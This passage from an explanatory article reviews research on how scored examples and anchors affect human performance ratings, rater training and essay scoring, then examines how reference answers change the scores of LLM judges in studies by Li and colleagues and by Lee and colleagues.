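| Worse | Worse | Equal | 2 |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | 1 |

Three answers can combine in 27 ways, 20 of which are illogical. For example, nobody can be better than the high example and worse than the low one. An illogical pattern may mean that the rater was careless or disagrees with the experts about which example is better.

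The conversion does not depend on how highly experts rate the high example. Suppose they rate one example of excellent teaching 6.4 on a seven-point scale and another 5.0. Whichever of the two is used, a lecturer judged better than the high example gets a 7.

### What happened when the examples became more extreme

In *Effects of Standard Extremity on Mixed Standard Scale Performance Ratings* (Barnes-Farrell and Weiss, 1983), 248 students from the classes of seven introductory psychology instructors each rated only their own instructor, expecting the instructor to receive the results as feedback. Each student used one of three randomly assigned versions of a mixed standard scale for four aspects of teaching. The examples came from an existing pool of statements whose levels earlier studies had measured. The middle examples were at the same level in all three versions, while the high and low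 ones varied across the versions from very extreme to fairly ordinary.

The table gives the average rating for each version, with the level of the high example in parentheses.

| Aspect of teaching | Most extreme examples | Moderately extreme examples | Least extreme examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | 4.11 (6.4) | 4.36 (5.9) | 4.63 (5.0) |
| Ability to motivate | 3.88 (6.4) | 5.10 (6.0) | 4.29 (5.0) |
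| Depth of knowledge | 4.57 (6.4) | 4.99 (5.7) | 5.54 (4.2) |
| Interpersonal relations | 4.84 (6.5) | 5.33 (5.8) | 5.23 (4.9) |

On all four aspects, the most extreme examples produced the lowest average rating, which was also the closest to the middle of the scale. The differences were clearly significant for ability to motivate and depth of knowledge and marginal for the other two. For depth of knowledge, the gap between the most and least extreme versions was 0.97 points, or about 0.66 standard deviations. The averages for motivation and interpersonal relations did not rise steadily as the examples became less extreme, because they were highest with the moderately extreme version.

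Barnes-Farrell and Weiss repeated the analysis using only the logical answer patterns. The differences on depth of knowledge and delivery grew to about 1.3 points, and the averages for ability to motivate now followed the predicted order. But this analysis kept fewer than half of the ratings of each aspect, and the students who answered logically may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Why extreme examples pull ratings toward the middle

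Most people fall between a nearly perfect example and a terrible one. A hypothetical case with four lecturers shows how such extreme examples change the average. In this case, raters compare each lecturer with the delivery examples without error, and the middle example stays at 3.8.

| Lecturer's actual level | High 6.4, low 1.5 | High 5.9, low 2.3 | High 5.0, low 2.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
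| 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6.2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Average of the four | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average if the lecturer at 2.0 were also at 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Extreme examples compress ratings toward the middle of the scale, which also shifts the average when most of the people being rated are on the same side of the middle. If two lecturers are good and two are bad, the good ones lose as much as the bad ones gain, so the average stays the same. If three are good and one is bad, most of the changes are losses, so the average falls. Barnes-Farrell and Weiss expected the average to change for this reason. They could not tell whether their seven instructors were mostly good, but they cite earlier evidence that teachers and employees usually are.

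They suggest that an organization with overly lenient ratings should choose high and low examples as near the ends of the scale as possible. That would probably lower the average, but in the table, the lecturers at 5.5 and 6.2 get the same rating with the most extreme examples, although one is clearly better. The two lecturers get different ratings with the moderately extreme examples because the high example happens to fall between them. An example is most useful for rating people near its level, so someone who mainly needs to distinguish good from very good work should put an example between those levels.

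Examples can also distort comparisons between different aspects of one person's work. Barnes-Farrell and Weiss warn that a profile of an employee's strengths and weaknesses could reflect the examples more than the employee. If the high example for delivery is at 6.4 and the high example for depth of knowledge is at 4.2, a lecturer at 5.5 on both will get a 5 for delivery and a 7 for knowledge.

The students did not know the examples' levels, so they could not allow for them. On a behaviorally anchored scale, an example at 6.4 appears next to 6.4 on the scale, so a rater can see that a slightly weaker lecturer still deserves about a 6. Much of the effect in this experiment therefore comes from the conversion rule and can be explained without range-frequency theory, which also predicts lower ratings after a better top example. But many ordinary rubrics are closer to the mixed standard scale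 than to a carefully scaled one. If a developer labels the best answer on hand "5" without measuring its level, a 5 will be harder to get in versions of the rubric where that answer is better.

### Did the examples change who came out on top?

Barnes-Farrell and Weiss also ranked the seven instructors by their average ratings in each version. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs. Seven people form 21 pairs, and without ties the formula is:

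τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For the overall rating, tau was 0.71 between the most and moderately extreme versions, which corresponds to 18 pairs in the same order and 3 reversed. It was 0.40 between the most and least extreme versions and 0.30 between the moderately and least extreme ones, where about a third of the pairs were reversed. For depth of knowledge, two of the three values were negative (−0.11 and −0.21), so those rankings were essentially unrelated.

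A school that promoted the top-ranked instructor might therefore have chosen a different person with a different set of examples. But the examples may not have caused the change. If raters compare accurately, changing the examples can create new ties on a single aspect of teaching, but it can't put a worse lecturer above a better one. Reversals must have another cause, and chance is an obvious candidate. Between 23 and 53 students rated each instructor, or roughly 8 to 18 per version. With 12 students and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, an instructor's average on one aspect has a standard error of about 0.4 points, enough to reorder instructors of similar quality. Two groups of students using identical scales would also have disagreed somewhat, but the experiment didn't include such a pair. Barnes-Farrell and Weiss had no simple explanation for the changes and no reason to think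 one ranking was more accurate than another.

About half of the answer patterns were also illogical, and only 21 of the 248 students gave logical patterns on all four aspects. Random answers would produce an illogical pattern 74% of the time (20 out of 27). For ability to motivate, the rate of illogical patterns rose from 49% with the most extreme examples to 76% with the least extreme ones, which is no better than random. Barnes-Farrell and Weiss had predicted such a rise because examples that are closer together are harder to tell apart, but it did not appear on the other three aspects.

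Illogical rating patterns may arise because students do not try very hard or because the format confuses them. In *Modifications in the format of the mixed standard scale*, Dickinson and Glebocki (1990) tested two remedies with 833 college students who rated their instructors. One version of the scale showed which aspect of teaching each example belonged to, another warned raters that their answers could be checked for logic, and a third did both. None produced fewer illogical patterns than the original. The versions did not differ in leniency or halo either, so hiding the scale's structure, its most distinctive feature, had no measurable benefit. In every version, students who gave more illogical patterns also tended to be more lenient and show more halo.

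### How many examples does a scale need?

More examples leave fewer gaps for a rater to fill in, but the evidence that this improves ratings is limited. In *Does Defining More Anchors on Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales Increase Rater Accuracy* (Iseral, 2020), online participants watched videos of a person interviewing for a job as a professor and rated the answers. Scales with five examples led to less overrating and underrating than scales with three, but the other measures of accuracy showed no significant difference.

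Byerly (2021), in *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, tried the same comparison with six short videos of university lectures. Raters gave each lecturer 13 ratings on five-point scales. One version of the scales had an example at every point, and the other only at 1, 3 and 5. Byerly measured accuracy by comparing the ratings with ones four experienced graduate students had agreed on.

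The 13 ratings were not significantly closer to the experts' with five examples than with three (p = 0.41), and Iseral's result for overrating and underrating did not recur (p = 0.09). The internal consistency of the ratings differed significantly for two of the six lectures. It was higher with five examples for one lecture and with three for the other.

Byerly's experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. About 204 people began it, but only 77 passed the attention checks, which asked for each professor's gender and subject. With groups of 41 and 36, a difference has to be about 0.45 standard deviations to reach significance. However, the experts had produced their own ratings with the five-example version, which should have favored participants who used it, and those participants still had no clear advantage.

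The two extra examples have to represent levels 2 and 4, where a rater can often guess the standard from the examples on either side. The middle of the scale probably needs an example more than those levels do, but good middle examples are hard to find, as they were in the US Army project. In *BARS and Those Mysterious, Missing Middle Anchors*, Brown, Sinclair and Hauenstein (2010) attribute part of the shortage to the rule that rejects examples when the standard deviation of the judges' ratings is too high.

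This rule is harder on middle examples because ratings have more room to spread there. Suppose 16 judges rate an incident from 1 to 9. If their average is 8.5, the standard deviation can be at most 2.0, which happens when fifteen judges give a 9 and one gives a 1. If their average is 5, it can be as large as 4.1, with eight judges at each end. The Army's limit of 1.333 therefore allowed two-thirds of the possible spread near the top of the scale but only one-third in the middle. Brown and colleagues propose using an index of agreement, a_wg(1), that takes this into account:

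a_wg(1) = 1 − 2 × (variance of the ratings) / (largest variance possible at that average)

The index is 1 when all the judges agree. A standard deviation of 1.333, the Army's limit, gives an index of about 0.8 for the incident with an average of 5 but only about 0.1 for the one with an average of 8.5. By this measure, judges at the limit agreed well about the middle incident and hardly at all about the high one. A project that used the index could keep more examples from the middle of the scale but would have to be stricter about those near the ends.

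### Specific behavior or general statements?

A very specific example is easy to picture but may not resemble anything the rater has seen. According to Byerly's review, the psychologist Walter Borman suggested in 1979 that raters have trouble matching the behavior they observe to such specific examples, and he proposed more general ones. Smith and Kendall had already placed broader statements alongside their specific incidents, and Bernardin and Smith reported in 1981 that adding general examples improved the quality of ratings. General statements might also reduce the bias that Murphy and Constans found, since a rater is less likely to treat "sometimes loses the audience" as a record of one moment in a lecture.

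Equally general statements can lead to different judgments. Cambon and Steiner compared statements about what a person does with statements about how other people treat that person. For the trait "honest", examples would be "someone who always admits his own mistakes" and "someone people go to for an objective opinion". In two experiments, participants rated seven people they had watched on videotape. They distinguished between the seven more clearly and accurately when rating statements about how others treat a person. They were better at separating one person's strengths from their weaknesses when rating statements about that person's own behavior. These statements were the items being rated, so the result applies only indirectly to anchors, but it suggests that examples of concrete behavior are more useful for feedback than for choosing the best candidate.

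### Single words and numbers as anchors

Many scales have no examples, only a word for each level. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook from the 1920s, advised against words such as "average", "very" and "excellent". It recommended adjectives whose meaning includes the degree, such as "fastidious" for someone extremely neat.

Common labels can also push ratings upward. French-Lazovik and Gibson (1984), in *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters*, found that the usual sets of labels are more negative than people believe. If "fair" sounds like a criticism, a rater describing ordinary work has to choose a higher label, and ratings cluster at the top. When French-Lazovik and Gibson used labels scaled against the range of real performance, both the average and the skew of the ratings changed. Barnes-Farrell and Weiss explained their results by assuming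 that most teachers and employees perform well, but if the evidence for that assumption consists of ratings, some of it may come from the labels.

The steps between labels may also be uneven, so that moving from "good" to "very good" takes a larger improvement than moving from "fair" to "good". *Selecting Response Anchors With Equal Intervals for Summated Rating Scales* measures how far apart people place the most common labels and how much their meanings overlap, so a scale's designer can choose labels that are roughly evenly spaced.

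The numbers beside a scale's labels can change ratings even when the labels stay the same. *Rating scales: numeric values may change the meaning of scale labels* describes a survey of 1,032 German adults who rated how successful they had been in life, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some used a scale from 0 to 10 and others used one from −5 to +5. On a common 11-point scale, their average ratings were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively. People may have been reluctant to give themselves a negative number, or the −5 may have made "not at all successful" sound like failure rather than a lack of success.

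## Do examples make human scoring more accurate overall?

Badly chosen examples can distort ratings, but without examples each rater decides what a "4" means. Finding out whether examples help overall requires comparing the same scale with and without them. Psychologists began running such comparisons in the 1970s, but for years they looked mainly at how lenient or how closely clustered the ratings were, and only later at whether the ratings were accurate.

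### Scales with and without examples

In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, Borman and Dunnette (1975) had 23 US Navy officers rate their subordinate officers on three forms: a behaviorally anchored scale, a scale with the same dimensions and definitions but no behavioral examples, and a trait scale, also without examples. They compared the forms on leniency, halo, agreement between raters, and how well the ratings separated one officer from another. The anchored scale did somewhat better than the other two on three of these four measures, but the choice of form explained no more than 5% of the variance in any of them.

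In a comparison of two groups of equal size, a difference that explains 5% of the variance has a Cohen's d of about 0.46, which is close to a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb. But 5% was the upper limit here, and 23 raters are too few for a precise estimate.

*An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) suggests that much of the benefit may not come from the examples. In the experiment, 30 graduate students rated three associate professors who had taught them one after another. Two of the rating forms used dimensions derived by Smith and Kendall's method, one with the behavioral examples and one without. The third used dimensions that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Leniency and one type of halo appeared on all three forms. There was some evidence that ratings on the two forms with derived dimensions were less lenient and better reflected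 real differences between the professors. People who collect and sort hundreds of incidents learn which aspects of a job are worth rating separately, and a form can keep that benefit without including the examples.

Frank Landy later recalled that he and Jim Farr read hundreds of articles from the previous thirty years for their 1980 review of performance rating. According to Cambon and Steiner, they found no clear evidence in favor of any one format and called for a moratorium on research into formats. Pulakos reached a similar conclusion in 1984, adding that other formats had sometimes outperformed behaviorally anchored scales, perhaps because some developers had departed from Smith and Kendall's procedure.

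Later evidence on agreement between raters is more favorable. Ohland, Layton and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Behavioral Anchors on Peer Evaluation Reliability*, compared three forms on which engineering students rated their teammates. Adding behavioral anchors to a form with a single question made the ratings significantly more reliable. With four raters, the reliability was 0.78, about the same as the 0.74 of a form with ten questions. These figures describe the combined judgment of four teammates. The Spearman-Brown formula, which relates reliability to the number of raters, gives the reliability of one teammate's rating:

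r₁ = r₄ / (4 − 3r₄) = 0.78 / (4 − 2.34) ≈ 0.47

With good anchors, students had nine fewer questions to answer, but a team's ratings would still be much worse if they came from only one rater. Teammates may also agree for bad reasons, such as all liking someone who did little of the work.

### Why less leniency and halo can mean less accuracy

Pulakos's review showed that ratings with less leniency or halo are not reliably more accurate. In an invented example of how this can happen, a rater scores two lecturers from 1 to 5 on an old form and then on a new one, and a panel of experts supplies the correct scores.

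| Lecturer and aspect | Experts | Old form | New form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann, organization | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ann, clarity | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ann, knowledge | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, organization | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, clarity | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben, knowledge | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average score | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average distance from the experts | n/a | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The old form looks worse by the traditional standards because its average is half a point too high and each lecturer gets the same score for everything. The new form has the correct average, and each lecturer's scores vary a good deal, but its scores are twice as far from the experts'. Ann is good at nearly everything, unlike Ben, so a rater who follows a general impression scores them fairly accurately.

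Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, use four measures of accuracy that the psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed in 1955. Each isolates one part of the error:

| Measure | What it compares with the experts | Old form | New form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elevation | The overall average | 0.50 | 0 |
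| Differential elevation | The gap between Ann and Ben | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Stereotype accuracy | The gaps between organization, clarity and knowledge, averaged over both lecturers | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Differential accuracy | Each lecturer's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses | 0.24 | 1.03 |

Lower numbers mean more accurate scores, despite the names. For example, the experts place Ann 1.33 points above the overall average and Ben 1.33 below it. Scores on the new form put them only 0.67 above and below, so its error in differential elevation is 0.67. The squares of the four numbers add up to the average squared error, which is 0.50 for the old form and 1.67 for the new one.

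A school choosing whom to promote needs small errors in differential elevation, while a lecturer who wants advice needs small errors in differential accuracy. Errors in elevation matter most when there is a fixed pass mark.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that if leniency and halo are poor signs of accuracy, then studies that found little difference between formats in leniency and halo are poor evidence that format doesn't matter. This helps the case for examples, because it means the disappointing reviews of around 1980 left open whether format affects accuracy.

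### A direct test

Hoffman and colleagues then tested accuracy in a laboratory. They had 151 undergraduates watch two videotaped meetings between a manager and a subordinate and rate the manager from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Three trained assessors had agreed on the correct scores. All the students had a form with definitions of the dimensions and a checklist of behaviors. For one group, the form also gave examples of effective and ineffective behavior. A second group took a 45-minute training session instead, and a control group had neither.

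| Measure | Examples on the form | Training | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the correct scores, transformed (higher is better) | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Elevation (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Differential elevation | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

An ordinary correlation cannot exceed 1, so the figures in the top row must have been transformed. If the transformation was Fisher's z, the usual choice, they correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.73 and 0.55. Calculated from the standard deviations that Hoffman and colleagues report, the benefit of examples on this measure is about d = 0.83, which is large, and the benefit of training is about d = 0.66.

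The examples helped less with the other four measures, and each of those differences alone could be due to chance. Students with examples missed the correct overall level by 0.63 points, compared with 0.71 for the control group. The improvement may have been small because the form labeled its examples "effective" or "ineffective" without giving them scores. Such examples can help a rater see that a manager is more decisive than sensitive, but not whether decisive behavior deserves a 3.5 or a 4.5. The training did include specific scores, and the trained group came closer to the correct level. Hoffman and colleagues report the difference between the two groups as significant, although the means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.1.

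This is the clearest evidence in favor of examples, because the forms were otherwise the same. But it comes from only two videos, and the students rated each manager right after watching. Hoffman and colleagues also tried a similar form on the job. Subordinates rated 131 managers on a standard form and, later, 190 other managers on a version with examples. The overlap between supposedly separate dimensions fell from 34% to 16%, and measurement error fell by 10%. However, the second form also added definitions, the two groups enrolled in different years, and nobody knew the managers' true performance.

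### Practicing on scored examples

Raters can also use examples before the real scoring starts. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains each dimension, describes the behavior that belongs at each level, and has the raters score sample performances. The trainer then gives the correct scores and explains them. The aim is for all raters to apply the same standard.

Pulakos tested how much this depends on the rating form. In the experiment, 144 students watched actors playing managers talking to a difficult subordinate. Half rated the quality of each performance on seven-point behaviorally anchored scales. The other half used behavioral observation scales, reporting how many times the manager did each of several things, from none to three or more.

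Pulakos designed a training program for each type of scale. The program for judging quality was frame-of-reference training. In the program for counting behavior, students were told to put off judging quality, memorized the list of behaviors, and learned to keep a mental tally. Both programs included practice on two videotapes, with feedback. The untrained students spent the same time on a role-playing exercise. Everyone then rated six new performances.

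| Form and measure | Trained to judge quality | Trained to count behavior | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchored scale: exact matches with the experts | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Anchored scale: average distance from the experts | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Observation scale: exact matches | 67% | 81% | 67% |
| Observation scale: average distance | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Every student who used the anchored scale had the same behavioral examples, so the rise in exact matches with the experts' scores, from 24% to 39%, is what practice and explanation added to the examples. The average distance from the experts' scores fell by about a third, but the trained students still missed the exact score most of the time.

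The percentages for the two forms are not comparable, because matching an expert is easier when there are only four possible answers. Pulakos therefore had experts place the managers on a separate 24-point scale and correlated the students' ratings with those placements. The form made almost no difference to the correlations, and training that matched the form raised them modestly. Converted back from their transformed values, the average correlations for untrained students were about 0.74 with the anchored scale and 0.76 with the observation scale. For students whose training matched their form, they were 0.83 and 0.81.

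Training in judging quality did not help students who had to count behaviors. Pulakos suggests that people who have judged a manager to be good tend to remember the things a good manager would do. On the anchored scale, neither training program brought ratings significantly closer to the experts' on the dimension "Establishing and Maintaining Rapport", perhaps because its definition and examples were more abstract than those of the other dimensions.

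Most other research supports frame-of-reference training. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), an early meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, compared it with three other types of training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and again found that the training makes ratings more accurate. The gains varied by measure of accuracy. One of the two largest was in correlation with the correct scores, which was also the measure that printed examples improved most in the experiment by Hoffman and colleagues.

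*Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested the parts of the training separately, against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The instruction itself made raters agree more with each other but did not make them more accurate than the control group. When a project has little time for training, it is therefore better to shorten the lecture before cutting the practice.

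Not every experiment has found a benefit. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees tying knots and stitching. The training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. The experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Experienced surgeons may also have less to learn about good stitching than students have about good management.

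A more general doubt is whether "accurate" in these experiments means more than agreement with experts. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman and Rentsch, 2009) found that training brought raters' idea of good performance closer to a reference standard, and that raters whose idea was closer also rated more accurately. If experts supply both the standard that raters learn and the scores that count as correct, the training will look successful even when the experts are wrong. This is a serious objection only if the scores are supposed to predict something else, such as who will do well in a job, rather than apply the experts' standard consistently.

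### Do examples protect against the other work being judged?

A fixed example might also make raters less likely to compare each person with the last one. In *Reducing assimilation and contrast effects on selection interview ratings*, Lubbe and Nitsche (2019) tested this in two experiments with videotaped job interviews. Behaviorally anchored scales reduced assimilation toward an earlier assessment by 40%. If an earlier candidate had pulled a rating up by one point, the scale would have cut that to 0.6. Contrast away from the earlier assessment also shrank, but not significantly, so the scales' effect on it remains uncertain.

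The same problem comes up in marking essays, where a scorer may read hundreds in a row. Paden (1986), in *The Potential Dual Effect of Context Effects and Score Level Effects*, defines a context effect as an essay getting a higher score after poor essays than it would after good ones. Large testing programs try to hold the standard steady with benchmark papers, also called anchor papers. Experienced scorers read a sample of real essays, agree on scores, and usually choose clear cases of each score as benchmarks. They keep other scored essays for practice and for a test that new scorers have to pass. During the real scoring, supervisors can mix in more essays with agreed scores to catch anyone whose standard has drifted. This is frame-of-reference training with regular checks. But if the experts choose only essays on which they readily agree, a scorer can pass every check and still be unreliable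 on borderline essays.

Range-frequency theory gives an idea of how much benchmarks could help. Suppose that an essay has a quality of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the scorer has just read either weak essays (between 10 and 30) or strong ones (between 70 and 90). The benchmarks for scores 1 to 5 are at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. With equal weight on range and rank, the formula gives these scores:

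| What the scorer compares the essay with | After weak essays | After strong essays | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five recent essays | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Five recent essays and the benchmarks | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Fifty recent essays and the benchmarks | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The top row exaggerates the effect, since no real scorer forgets every essay but the last five, but the direction is plausible. Benchmarks at both ends fix the range, so a decent essay no longer looks like the best or worst possible. They also add essays above and below it, though this benefit shrinks as recent essays outnumber the benchmarks. On this account, scorers should reread the benchmarks during a long session, and a program that shows them only at the start will lose some of the protection.

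The effect is hard to measure in real scoring. Paden points out that when scorers reread an essay among stronger ones, any change in its score may depend on its earlier score as well as on the essays around it. For example, an essay that first received the top score can only keep it or lose points, whatever surrounds it. A fair test needs essays with the same first score, some reread among strong essays and some among weak ones.

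Testing programs can also correct scores after essays are read. *Making Essay Test Scores Fairer With Statistics* (Braun and Wainer, 1989) describes a statistical adjustment, set in the College Board's Advanced Placement exams, that makes final grades depend less on who read an essay and when. This kind of adjustment can correct for a reader who is always strict or was strict on one day. But if it shifts all of that day's scores by the same amount, it cannot fix the score of one average essay that was marked down because it followed a brilliant one.

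### When examples are worth the effort

Examples help human scorers most when they practice scoring them and learn where they went wrong. When time is limited, feedback is therefore more useful than additional examples, as long as the scores they are checked against are accurate. Several experts should score the practice work separately before discussing it, because a trainer who relies on one person's scores will teach that person's quirks to everyone.

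The examples printed on the form serve a different purpose, to remind scorers of the standard afterwards. They need to be typical of their level, because an unrepresentative moment easily biased the ratings in Murphy and Constans's experiment. They should also cover several levels, including those near any pass mark, since Barnes-Farrell and Weiss found that moving the top and bottom examples changed the average. If the scores themselves matter and not just their order, each example should show the score the experts agreed on.

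None of this solves the problem of memory. *Pay for Performance* (National Research Council, 1991) noted that supervisors may remember an employee as "responsible" or "disorganized" and then reconstruct the behavior from that judgment when they have to report it on a form. Pulakos doubted that even trained raters could recall specific behavior after six months or a year, and thought it might be essential for them to write it down as it happened.

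## What do scored reference answers and worked examples do to a model judge?

Human scorers may forget the benchmark papers during a long session or compare an essay with the one before it. A model judge usually grades each essay in a separate call, with the example in the prompt every time and without the previous essay. The example may be the only other piece of work in the prompt, so the choice of example could matter more than it does for human scorers.

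The two main kinds of examples for model judges are reference answers and worked examples. A reference answer responds to the same question as the answer being judged. A worked example contains a different question, an answer to it, and the score or verdict that answer deserves. AI researchers call a prompt with a few worked examples "few-shot" and one with dozens or more "many-shot".

### A full-mark answer to the same question

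Li and colleagues tested how reference answers affect five model judges: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of Qwen3, and Mistral Small. The judges used a 1-to-5 scale to grade 2,780 answers from the BiGGen Bench benchmark and 2,001 from another benchmark, FLASK. People had already scored all these answers, and every question came with a reference answer worth full marks. Each judge graded every answer once without the reference and once with it.

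| Judge | BiGGen Bench: scores that changed | BiGGen Bench: mean absolute deviation | FLASK: scores that changed | FLASK: mean absolute deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 0.56 | 45.6% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 0.49 | 45.1% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 0.77 | 44.6% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 0.44 | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 35.4% | 0.41 | 48.6% | 0.62 |

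The reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores. The changed scores moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.6 points in nine of the ten cases, and by about 2 points in the tenth, Qwen3-32B on BiGGen Bench. These averages are the mean absolute deviation divided by the flip rate.

The reference's content may not have caused all these flips. Li and colleagues also changed the prompt in ways that left the standard the same. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with Roman numerals changed about 16% of GPT-4o's scores on each benchmark. Listing the level descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen Bench, more than the reference did. Some flips may also be random, even though Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports that averaging eight identical calls at that setting raised GPT-5.4's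 accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which means the calls did not always give the same scores.

### Were the changed scores errors?

The judge's scores may have been less accurate without a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges without a reference tend to be generous. On a scale from 1 to 10, the better of two responses often got more than 8, and the worse one got only slightly less. In Li and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 when it had no reference. A full-mark answer could show such a judge how good an answer must be to earn a 5.

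Many of the flips seem to have been corrections, because on both benchmarks the full-mark reference gave the best or nearly the best rank correlation with human scores. Without a reference, GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores was 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK. With a full-mark reference and a majority vote over three runs, it was 0.60 and 0.63, though the vote probably accounts for part of the gain.

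*RAVEL* (2026), which evaluates how well language models write and edit text, reports a much larger benefit. Its judge scored pairs of texts that people had also scored. When the task was to write a whole piece, the judge preferred the same text as people did 92% of the time. Removing the reference cut this agreement to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the rubric instead cut it to 72%. The reference also mattered more than the rubric on the other three tasks, although by as little as four points.

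These results don't show how many individual flips were improvements, because a correlation can rise while a good share of the scores get worse. The direct test is to check whether each changed score moved closer to the human score. A judge with a flip rate of 45% might have moved 30% of all scores closer and 15% farther away, or 23% closer and 22% farther away. The reference would clearly have helped only in the first case.

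It is also unclear whether the reference helped by clarifying what the scores mean. A full-mark answer contains the facts and steps that a good answer needs, so a judge can use it as an answer key. This would help even if the judge already knew how good a 5 should be. An example about a different question can't serve as an answer key.

### Did the text pull the scores, or the label?

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with reference answers worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to the reference's score. This looks like assimilation, and it is harder to defend than the flips from the full-mark answer, because the same answer can't deserve about 2 points with one reference and about 4 with another. Agreement with people was also lower than with the full-mark reference.

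Li and colleagues conclude that a full-mark answer is the best choice of reference. That is sensible advice for anyone who can use only one, but part of the full-mark answers' advantage could be due to who wrote them. They came with the benchmarks, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the other answers to fit the level descriptions.

The cause of the pull is even less certain, because the reference's text and its score label always changed together. A 2-point reference was a poor answer labeled "Score 2", and a 4-point reference was a good answer labeled "Score 4".

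A crossed design would separate the effects of the text and the label. For each question, the experimenter takes one poor answer and one good answer and shows each of them with a 2 in some prompts and a 4 in others. The judge grades the same batch of answers under all four combinations. The average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Reference text | Label: 2 | Label: 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
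| Poor answer | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Good answer | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Raising the label adds 0.8 points regardless of the text. Better text lowers the score by 0.2 points under either label, as expected if a better example makes the judge stricter. Li and colleagues' design includes only the top left and bottom right cells. The 0.6-point difference between those cells would look as if better writing raised the scores, although here it lowers them.

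Adding two conditions, a text without a label and a label without a text, would help show the separate effects of the writing and the number. The experiment should also use several texts for each level, in case one is unusual in length or style. Two of the four combinations have the wrong label, so a judge that follows the prompt will disagree with human scorers in those conditions. The design can therefore identify what causes a shift, but testing whether correctly labeled examples make scores more accurate still requires a comparison with human scores.

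### When the reference answer is wrong

A reference can also contain a false answer, either because someone made a mistake or because the facts have changed since. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied how judges handle this by replacing the correct answers in references for factual questions with false ones. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible false answer was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random one was Joyce John II, who never played football.

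Thirteen judges then decided whether other answers were correct according to the reference. Half of these answers matched the true answer and half matched the false one. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as right if it followed the reference, even when the reference was false. These are the results for four of the judges on science questions with random replacements:

| Judge | Verdicts that follow a true reference | Verdicts that follow a false reference |
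| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen3-30B did no better than chance with a false reference. Most of their errors were rejections of answers that matched it. Accuracy fell more when the false answer named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. The drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues used a false answer that the judge itself had given to the question. The judges could evidently do the comparison, but they relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference.

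Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only a little. On the science questions with random replacements, its accuracy fell by 49 points with the standard prompt, and adding worked examples did not change that. A firmer instruction reduced the fall to 34 points. Asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66 points, although the same request helped when the false answers were plausible.

GPT-5 followed the reference almost perfectly, which is what Lee and colleagues wanted from a judge. But if a reference is false by mistake, a judge that follows it will accept a false answer or reject a true one. Judged by the true answers, GPT-5 was wrong about 95% of the time on the questions with false references, and GPT-4o only about half the time. Checking the references is therefore more important when the judge follows them more closely.

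These were short factual answers, and the judge only had to compare names or terms. In longer work, a reference may be right about the main point but have other weaknesses, such as a missing step. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 would penalize answers that are better than such a reference.

### One scored example about a different question

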